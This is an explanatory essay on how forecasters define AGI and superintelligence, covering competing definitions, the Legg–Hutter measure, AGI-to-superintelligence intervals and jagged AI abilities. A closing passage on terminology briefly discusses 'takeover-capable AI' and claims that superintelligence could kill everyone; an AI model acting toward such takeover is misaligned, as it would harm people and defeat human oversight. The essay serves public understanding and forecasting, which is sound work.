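# Why researchers who expect AGI soon disagree about superintelligence: its definition, its conditions and its date

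## What is agreed and what is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and writing software. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person in every intellectual activity, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Good also argued that machines able to improve themselves would soon leave human intelligence far behind, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* associates the term AGI with a small community of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s,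 when most people in the field thought the aim absurd. These researchers assumed that a machine that reached human level would go on to surpass it.

Many researchers now expect AGI within about ten years, but they disagree about when superintelligence will follow. Some expect it a few months after AGI, others decades after. The disagreement is partly about what the two terms mean and partly about how fast AI will improve.

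### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the term for a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which includes nursing, plumbing and driving, so on a strict reading AGI would require capable robots. Genewein and colleagues count only cognitive tasks and leave forecasts about robotics aside. The two definitions also set different levels of performance. In a paid occupation, the natural comparison is with the people who do the job, most of whom are trained for it. Genewein and colleagues use the median person, who has no training in most specialised tasks and could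 not draft a contract or repair a database, so their bar is much lower in those fields. OpenAI also requires a high degree of autonomy. An assistant that wrote, calculated and translated as well as an ordinary person, but needed a supervisor to check it every hour, could count as AGI for Google DeepMind's researchers and would fall short of OpenAI's charter.

OpenAI now relies less on the term "AGI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from the chief executive, Sam Altman, as more concerned with the present than the 2018 charter, though OpenAI's *Our principles* still uses the phrase "other AGI efforts".

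Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are two regions some distance apart. The continuum comes from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. They do not claim that anything special happens at the level of the median human. Ben Goertzel of the SingularityNET Foundation, one of the pioneers whom Musser interviewed, likewise says that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

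AI systems also advance unevenly along that continuum. Current models already exceed people at many tasks and fail at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start. Much of the remaining progress toward superintelligence would then consist of improving at the tasks the system does worst.

### The shared premise and the people who hold it

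Not everyone in the field agrees that AGI is about ten years away or less. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and human researchers checked, reviews the published forecasts. Some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, have central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers cited in the report has a median estimate of 2047, for the more demanding target of machines that outperform humans at every task.

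The dispute about superintelligence is mainly among people who accept the ten-year premise or something near it. Some of them have long held this view. Shane Legg, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is one of the main parties to the dispute. His colleagues include Eli Lifland, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as the top-ranked forecaster in a RAND forecasting programme. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very quickly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive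 in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

Genewein, Legg and their co-authors are more reserved. They describe the ways AGI could develop into superintelligence and the obstacles to each, and treat how quickly this would happen as an open research question.

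Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an audience in India that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. He also called current AI abilities "spiky", meaning very strong in some fields and weak in others.

Goertzel also expects machines to pass the human level but is less impressed by the current ones. He told Musser that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, does only what he could do himself, though faster, and still lacks a creative spark.

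Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now works at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that aims to build safe superintelligence. According to a summary of his position on the website Frontier Voices, he reasons that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer can do everything that people can. This is an argument that AGI and superintelligence are possible, but it doesn't include a date for either.

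Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, is a borderline member of the group because he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than the large language models behind today's chatbots. Those models learn mainly during training, before customers use them. In a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes Byrnes as believing that developers cannot turn the later stages of that training into genuine continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. On this view, faster progress in language models is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because they will not become superintelligent themselves.

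The philosopher Toby Ord is an outlier on timing. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he explains why he thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake the economy and society, is likely a decade away.

### The AGI date and the interval

The date of the first superintelligence is the date of the first AGI plus the interval between them. Forecasters often state only one of these three figures. Genewein and colleagues suggest when AGI may come but leave the interval open. Tim Rocktäschel, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, gave an interval as a personal opinion in Live Science's *Artificial superintelligence (ASI)*, saying superintelligence would follow AGI "shortly, maybe a few years after that". Turner gave only the time until superintelligence, 18 months. That figure could reflect very different beliefs about how AI improves.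 It could mean that AGI is already here and superintelligence will take another 18 months, or that AGI is a year away and superintelligence will follow six months later.

The AI Futures Project forecasts "timelines", the dates at which AI reaches given milestones, separately from "takeoff", the speed of progress once AI does much of the research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group planned to revise both forecasts quarterly.

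The length of the interval between AGI and superintelligence depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2032. One thinks the language models of 2023 were already AGI, which makes the interval nine years. The other reserves the term for AI that outperforms leading experts and expects that in 2031, which makes the interval one year. They seem to disagree about how fast progress will be, but they may expect exactly the same events.

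For a given AGI date, the time from AGI to superintelligence depends on four choices. One is how far above humans a superintelligence must be, and above which humans, since beating every individual is easier than beating a large organisation of experts. Another is how many fields it must reach that level in. Turner already calls AI "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, and anyone who thought excellence in a few such fields was enough would expect almost no gap.

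Forecasters may also add conditions that have little to do with task scores, most commonly continual learning. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Another possible condition is that a system has lasting, coherent preferences that guide everything it does. A forecaster may include continual learning in the definition of superintelligence, or may claim that no system will reach superhuman performance without it. Evidence could refute the second claim but not the first, which is about the meaning of a word.

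The last choice is the assumed speed of progress, on which the evidence is recent and disputed. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Anthropic had redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two companies really differ.

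Speed also determines how much the other three choices matter. Suppose a strict definition requires ten more years of research, at the old pace, than a lenient one. Choosing the strict definition then delays the date by ten years if research continues at that pace, but by only six months if AI has by then made research twenty times faster. People who expect a rapid feedback loop therefore have less need for an exact definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reasons this way when he writes that a superhuman AI researcher would build better AI and so lead quickly to superintelligence in the traditional sense. For those who expect slow progress, the choice of definition can move the date from this decade to the middle of the century.

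### Why definitions separate as the goal comes near

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, compared the trouble with these terms to using "the Bay Area" as a destination. The name is clear enough for a driver leaving Los Angeles, more than three hundred miles away, because the same road leads to both San Jose and Oakland. Those cities are about forty miles apart, so a driver who has reached the Bay Area needs to know which one to go to.

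When Legg and Kurzweil made their forecasts in about 2000, AGI seemed more than twenty-five years away, so a disagreement of three or four years over what would count as AGI mattered little. That disagreement is now at least as large as the whole remaining wait. Musser found that people looking at the same machines variously date AGI to the past, the near future and some later time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI came with the first large language models, because their mastery of language made the set of tasks one could give them open-ended. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or become imminent with Astra. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness denies that today's systems qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to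 consume the whole internet to learn.

People are also starting to use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Mowshowitz applies the word to an AI that can fully automate AI research and to one that can do all digital work. Genewein and colleagues would place even a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Mowshowitz also points out that people who discuss "timelines" may not mean when AI will gain a particular ability. They may mean, for example, when it will first have a large effect on the physical world or when human decisions will no longer be able to change the outcome.

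Irving's comparison does not fully explain the dispute, because different definitions can produce widely separated forecasts even when the goal is distant. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians were 69 years apart even though neither goal was close at the time. On the RAND reading, full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability.

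Researchers who agree on a definition can still disagree about the date. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The AI Futures Project is a small example. Lifland and colleagues define "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Although they share this definition and the same evidence, their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

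## Which humans a superintelligence must surpass, and by how much

Members of the AI Futures Project agree more closely on a definition of superintelligence than most forecasters do. Published definitions all describe AI that outperforms humans at a very wide range of cognitive tasks, but they differ on whether it must outperform individuals or organised groups, and by how much.

### Better than any one person

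The lowest bar is in "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems by the share of people they outperform. A "competent" general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The top level is superintelligence, which "outperforms 100% of humans". The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in the language.

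This definition sets no margin, so a system that beat the best human at each task by the smallest measurable amount would reach the top level. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, where any success would outperform everyone. They do not offer a benchmark for their levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, still describes a lack of empirical grounding that makes progress hard to communicate.

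Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "competent" level, but that level compares an AI with skilled adults, while they compare it with the median person. The choice of comparison group changes when the interval between AGI and superintelligence begins, because an AI will match ordinary people at law well before it matches the median lawyer.

Good (1966) also compared machines with individuals, but required an ultraintelligent machine to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all" the fields that matter to people. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions that Good's wording rules out.

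Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. Later definitions often include only some of these forms.

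In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. According to CBS News, the petition defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human separately or everyone working together. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people combined would "certainly count". He offered this as a clear case, so a weaker system might also count.

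Good, Bostrom and the petition do not quantify "far", "greatly" and "significantly". The AI Futures Project does in its forecasting model, where it defines an ASI as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

To compare the two leads, the group measures both in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities spread around the average. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. The share of those people whom the AI outperforms gives its percentile, and the normal (bell-shaped) curve converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median. The requirement is then:

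(ASI − best human) = 2 × (best human − median professional)

The median professional is at zero on this scale, so an ASI must be three times as far up it as the best human. If the best human is one in a million, they are about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and the ASI is about 14.3 above it. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 would be that able. Since 10^45 is far more people than could ever live, the scale is hard to picture, though it is useful for arithmetic.

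To keep the bar steady, the AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if they had all trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how many people entered each profession and how good they were. The project also describes ASI in practical terms, as a system that could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States at the required level, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

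Some tasks have a ceiling that makes such a lead impossible. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, can only draw against a competent child. The definition works best for open-ended tasks such as research or strategy, where a system could far outperform the best human, but ability is also hardest to measure on these tasks.

### Better than organised groups

Several definitions compare superintelligence with groups rather than individuals, because groups can solve problems that none of their members can solve alone. The top level in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to beat "expert ensembles", which are either vetted sets of human experts or the best existing automated tools, in every tested family of tasks. The system must also keep improving itself and score near the maximum for coordination and embodiment.

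For each family of tasks, the formula divides the system's average lead by the standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved that average and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a system leads by an average of one point, with a standard deviation of ten points across tasks. Over 100 tasks the result is 1, which could easily be luck, but over 10,000 tasks it is 10, which is very unlikely to be. A system can therefore meet this standard with a tiny lead if the test has enough tasks, whereas the AI Futures Project requires a large lead.

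*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a higher bar for AGI, so the interval between AGI and superintelligence starts much later. Its "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which the essay likens to the ability of a large collection of such experts combined. Superintelligence outperforms "collective human expertise", whether in generality, quality, speed or some other respect. The essay suggests, as a minimum, many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. A system that narrowly beat every individual human would be superintelligent by Morris and colleagues' definition but only AGI by this one.

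Genewein and colleagues describe a group most concretely. Their ASI reliably outperforms "tens of thousands of well-coordinated expert-level humans" who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes in a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They chose a high bar partly because one ASI might consist of millions of parallel instances, and they wanted to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins.

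The human experts in this comparison may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. People with better tools can do more, so a comparison with present-day humans would become harder for an AI to win each year. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Morris and colleagues similarly leave open whether people in a benchmark should have tools, including AI tools.

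Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter alternative that they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. This bar could be much higher, because people may remain useful to an AI long after it has surpassed them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would fail the test if a grandmaster could still improve its play. The paper rejects this definition partly because of its name, since an ASI would still need people to judge which results they found useful and worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to the thinking.

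Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, distinguish "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI vastly outstrips human intelligence, and both individuals and real-world groups are "completely unable to compete" with it in any practically important domain.

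The phrase "real-world groups" lowers this bar in one respect, because real groups quarrel, duplicate work and lose information, unlike the ideally coordinated experts whom Genewein and colleagues imagine. The bar is higher in another respect, because beating a group does not necessarily mean that the group could not compete. Practically important domains also include politics and war, where the losing side often does serious damage to the winner. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could be dangerous without being this capable, and they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

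### The Legg–Hutter measure

Each of these definitions depends on a human comparison. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence without one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, by how well it would do across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its score. An environment μ is a rule that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A maze, a card game and a simulated economy could all be environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so that no single environment dominates the sum.

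K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each additional bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit description (1/1,048,576).

Legg and Hutter needed a weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. They justified theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

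The formula favors breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, would have a very low score, because chess needs a long description and the machine could do nothing else. A simple program that recorded which actions had brought rewards, and usually repeated the best one, would play terrible chess but score higher, because it would learn easy patterns in a great many environments.

Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on the continuum that this measure provides. The measure is also the limit that a test of intelligence would approach as its range of tasks became broader. They do not apply it literally, and they accept that "all computable tasks" may be too broad a standard for anyone interested in human affairs. One could restrict the sum to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical results about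 AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the scale. AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given what it has observed, but no computer can run it.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence sets no threshold for superintelligence because its formula doesn't refer to people. Researchers couldn't set one at, say, ten times the human score, because nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether it might be lower than that of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

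Computing the score for a machine is no easier, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Program lengths also depend on the computing language, so the choice of language can change how two agents rank, although Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for very intelligent machines. The DeepMind definition uses groups of experts to set a threshold for superintelligence, which the formula lacks.

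### An example: 100,000 copies of an expert

Suppose a developer builds an AI that matches but does not surpass the best human expert in every field. The developer runs 100,000 copies, each thinking at ten times human speed, which together do a million expert-years of work every year. Ten thousand human experts would need ten years to do 100,000 expert-years of work, which the copies could do in about five weeks.

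The table applies the main definitions to this system, first to a single copy's ability and then to everything the copies produce together.

| Definition | One copy's ability | The whole system's output |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Fails: it ties with the best human | Passes: no individual can produce as much |
| Good | Fails | Passes if producing far more counts as surpassing |
| Bostrom's quality form | Fails | Fails: the copies are no smarter together, only more productive |
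| Future of Life Institute | Fails | Passes against each human; probably fails against all humans together |
| AI Futures Project | Fails: its lead over the best human is zero | Fails: the required lead is in quality |
| Genewein and colleagues, expert groups | Fails | Passes if the copies work together as well as people do |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | Fails | Could pass: 10,000 more experts would add only 1 percent to the labour |
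| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Fails | Probably fails: large groups could still compete in some domains |

Every entry in the middle column is a failure, so the system could count as superintelligent only because of the number and speed of its copies. It isn't a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's standards either, because it is only ten times as fast as a human and he requires a larger speedup.

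Whether the system passes the expert-group test depends on how well its copies combine their work. If they combine it as well as people do, they do in one calendar year what a group of 100,000 experts would do in ten. This holds even for problems whose steps must be done in order, because each copy gets ten years of thinking time. If the copies cannot combine their work at all, the system does only what one expert could do in ten years, which is far too little to match a research field.

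Copies of an AI would probably combine their work better than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can duplicate an AI's memory exactly and that copies can share what they learn at high speed, while people must explain things to one another in words. But identical copies also have identical blind spots, so if one of 100,000 copies overlooks a flaw in a proof, the rest may overlook it too. Among ten thousand human experts who trained in different places under different teachers, one may notice what the others missed.

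An AI's skill at its own tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well many such AIs would work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that employ both humans and machines, treats competence and coordination as separate dimensions of an AI's capability. On that view, the example gives too little information for a verdict, since it specifies how well each copy does its own work but not how well it works with others.

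Running more copies of a system also cannot speed up some work, such as a trial that must follow patients for ten years. Genewein and colleagues list such experiments among the basic limits on any superintelligence, unless it can simulate them accurately enough. A system that beat every expert group at mathematics in five weeks could still be no faster than human researchers in parts of medicine.

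Even if the copies' work adds up, a forecaster must still decide whether quantity can make up for a lack of quality. More labour is enough for some problems, such as checking a million lines of software for errors, but others may need an idea that none of the experts would have, however long they tried. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies would not make any single model more intelligent, but think a large organisation of copies could be collectively much more intelligent. The AI Futures Project's definition requires a lead in quality, which no number of copies can replace.

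These definitions therefore cannot be ranked in a single order from easiest to hardest to meet. The system in the example might meet the expert-group test but would clearly fall short of the AI Futures Project's margin. A brilliant system so expensive that only one copy could run might meet that margin but fail the expert-group test, because even with better ideas than any human, it would have too little capacity to do a research field's work in a year.

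The choice of definition affects how long it takes to get from expert-level AI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. Suppose a developer could at first run only enough copies to supply 1,000 expert-years of work a year. If all the growth went into running more or faster copies, they would supply a million expert-years a year after three years. Under the expert-group definition, that growth could turn an expert-level AI into a superintelligence without any improvement in what a single copy can do, but under the AI Futures Project's definition it would bring the AI no closer to superintelligence.

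People who worry about AI risk also disagree about what counts as one system. An "instance" could be a single chain of reasoning, everything that runs the same software or everything that belongs to one owner. One argument is that the label matters less than how well the instances coordinate, and that the better they coordinate, the more sense it makes to assess them as one system. The fair human comparison would then be the intelligence that people can coordinate, which is much less than the sum of eight billion minds.

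### Better equipment or a different intelligence

One critic argues that "superintelligence" is the wrong word for advantages in speed, memory and copying, which are all improvements in equipment. Researchers who use the word often suggest a kind of thinking that humans could never reach, but the advantages they list are faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge. A crane can lift far more than a person, but it is still doing the same thing. The critic would prefer to call such AI "super-equipped", because that term presents the danger as a familiar one, of ordinary mistakes and conflicting instructions at enormous speed and scale.

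The critic also tests the idea of a higher kind of intelligence by asking whether its results could be explained to humans, given unlimited time. A result that nobody could explain would be hard to recognise as intelligent at all. If people can always follow the explanation, the gap between them and the AI is one of resources.

This argument does not affect most of the definitions above, because they concern performance. Morris and colleagues' first principle is to define AI by what it can do rather than by how it does it. Legg and Hutter likewise write in *Universal Intelligence* that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. An AI that outdid a whole research field in a year using only familiar methods would meet the expert-group test.

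The point about explanations is also weaker than it looks, because following a proof is much easier than finding one. People might understand each of a superintelligence's discoveries after years of study and still be unable to make the next one, or to respond before the AI had made more.

The objection is stronger against Bostrom's quality form, which requires more than extra speed or copies. The critic's argument that no such form can exist depends on a personal theory that intelligence consists of exactly eight ways of dealing with constraints, so better equipment can only help a mind use them better. Even if this theory were correct, it would not show how close the best humans are to using all eight perfectly, so an AI could still have much better judgement than any person.

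### Whether to keep the plain word

"Superintelligence" now refers both to a system that narrowly beats each individual human and to one that all of humanity together couldn't compete with. Some people who write about AI risk have started to call the second kind "overwhelming superintelligence" and to let others use the plain word as they like. They mean an AI so far ahead that humanity could keep up only by changing fundamentally, for example by enhancing its own intelligence.

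Their case is practical. People already say "superintelligence" for AI that is brilliant at some programming tasks and loses focus on others. Many safety researchers will work on moderately superhuman systems and will want a convenient name for them. Anyone who insisted on the older sense would have to start each conversation by arguing about vocabulary. A clumsy phrase is also less likely to drift in meaning, because nobody is tempted to use it casually.

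Their opponents want to reserve the unqualified word "superintelligence" for the strongest systems. They argue that Bostrom defined it clearly and that current AI, like a pocket calculator, does not meet his definition. They also argue that "super" implies a large margin, as in Superman, who is far stronger than the strongest human. If companies stretch the word for marketing, they think researchers should resist and find new terms for the weaker systems, because otherwise researchers will have to give up another term whenever one becomes fashionable.

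Superintelligence has never had one agreed meaning. Good compared his machine with individuals and Bostrom wrote simply of "humans", while definitions that use groups are more demanding. This history supports forecasters who add "overwhelming", since the word at least rules out the weaker readings.

The adjective "overwhelming" causes another problem, because whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence. An AI only a little smarter than humans might overwhelm an unprepared world, even if strict safeguards might stop a much smarter one. Some participants therefore prefer "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger without specifying a level of intelligence. A forecast for takeover-capable AI would have to account for computer security and government readiness, so its date could change even if AI progressed exactly as expected.

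## Whether superhuman ability in some fields is enough

After deciding how far ahead of people a superintelligence must be, a forecaster must decide how many fields it must lead in. The number of fields matters because AI improves unevenly. In November 2026 an AI model helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but months earlier the leading models had failed at counting puzzles that ordinary people solve almost every time. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged".

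### The strongest and weakest fields

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge's proof was unusual because a computer could check it. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its 17 million lines are far more than anyone could read.

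By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that their agreement is convincing because programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, followed by a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

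The proof is strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but a person and an AI produced it together. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This suggests that he contributed more earlier. He also released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. After an earlier AI result in July, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that people could check it, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." An AI might therefore be better than people at finding proofs and worse at explaining them.

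Progress in mathematics has also been fast. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem, but that neither people nor AI had made any on the hypothesis itself. The proof came about three months later.

AI is also strong in software. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. These feats are impressive, but neither tested AI directly against the best human programmers.

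AI does far worse than people on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models at their highest effort settings on 85 puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting faces or tangled loops. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles (10.6 percent) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, and the lowest score among them was 94.1 percent. Three people is a small sample, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Models released since may do better.

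AI remains weak at physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks. The review also lists lasting memory as a weakness of current models.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) estimates how able several AI systems are along eight dimensions. The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning actions, working out how to reach a goal, and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The systems differed in overall level, but their strengths and weaknesses fell in much the same order. If that pattern persists as models improve, their weak abilities will improve too but stay behind the strong ones. However, the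 paper compares different systems at one time, so it cannot show whether the order will last.

### Three rules for judging an uneven system

Suppose the best human in each field scores 1, and an AI scores 3 in mathematics, 2 in coding, 1.2 in persuasion, 0.6 in long-run strategy and 0.4 in common sense. A forecaster needs a rule for deciding whether this AI is superintelligent, and three simple rules give different results.

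| Rule | Result | Does the AI surpass the best humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 1.44 | Yes |
| Score in the weakest field | 0.4 | No |
| Share of fields above the best human | 60% | Depends on the share required |

The average lets strength in one field make up for weakness in another. If the AI's mathematics score doubled to 6, its average would rise to 2.04, though it would be no better at strategy. Averaging also requires a common unit, but it is unclear what "three times as good as the best mathematician" means. An AI might prove three times as many theorems in a year without being able to prove any harder ones.

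One remedy is to cap each score, as *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* does in its overall index. The index combines ten scores, such as planning, memory and autonomy, each capped at 1. With the same cap, the AI in the example would score 1 in its three best fields, and its average would fall to 0.8. The index also multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole index zero.

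Under the weakest-field rule, strength in one field cannot make up for weakness in another. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, follows this rule when he defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" (quoted in Outlook India). The rule is clear, but under it an AI that outdid every scientist and statesman would not qualify if counting tangled loops were on the list of tasks and it could not do that. The date of superintelligence therefore depends on the hardest task for AI that anyone puts on the list.

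The third rule, the share of fields, needs no common unit because it depends only on whether the AI is better than the best human in each field. It ignores the size of the gap, so a score of 0.99 counts the same as a score of 0.01. Definitions that refer to "virtually all" tasks use this rule without specifying an exact share.

The Kardashev-style paper does name one. Its formula for the share, which it calls coverage, is:

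Γ = (1/N) × Σ χ(Fᵢ), summed over all N families of tasks

Here Fᵢ is one family of tasks, such as algebra problems or contract drafting. χ(Fᵢ) is 1 if the system has a clear lead over the experts (the paper suggests two standard errors) and 0 otherwise. Γ is the share of families with a clear lead, and it must be at least 0.95 for a superintelligence. If the three leads in the example are clear, Γ is 3/5, or 0.6.

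The paper also requires a clear lead in every family, which would make Γ exactly 1 and the 0.95 cut-off redundant. It acknowledges this and keeps the cut-off "as a reminder". The two conditions could give very different dates, because with 20 families a system could reach 0.95 and still fail in one of them, possibly strategy.

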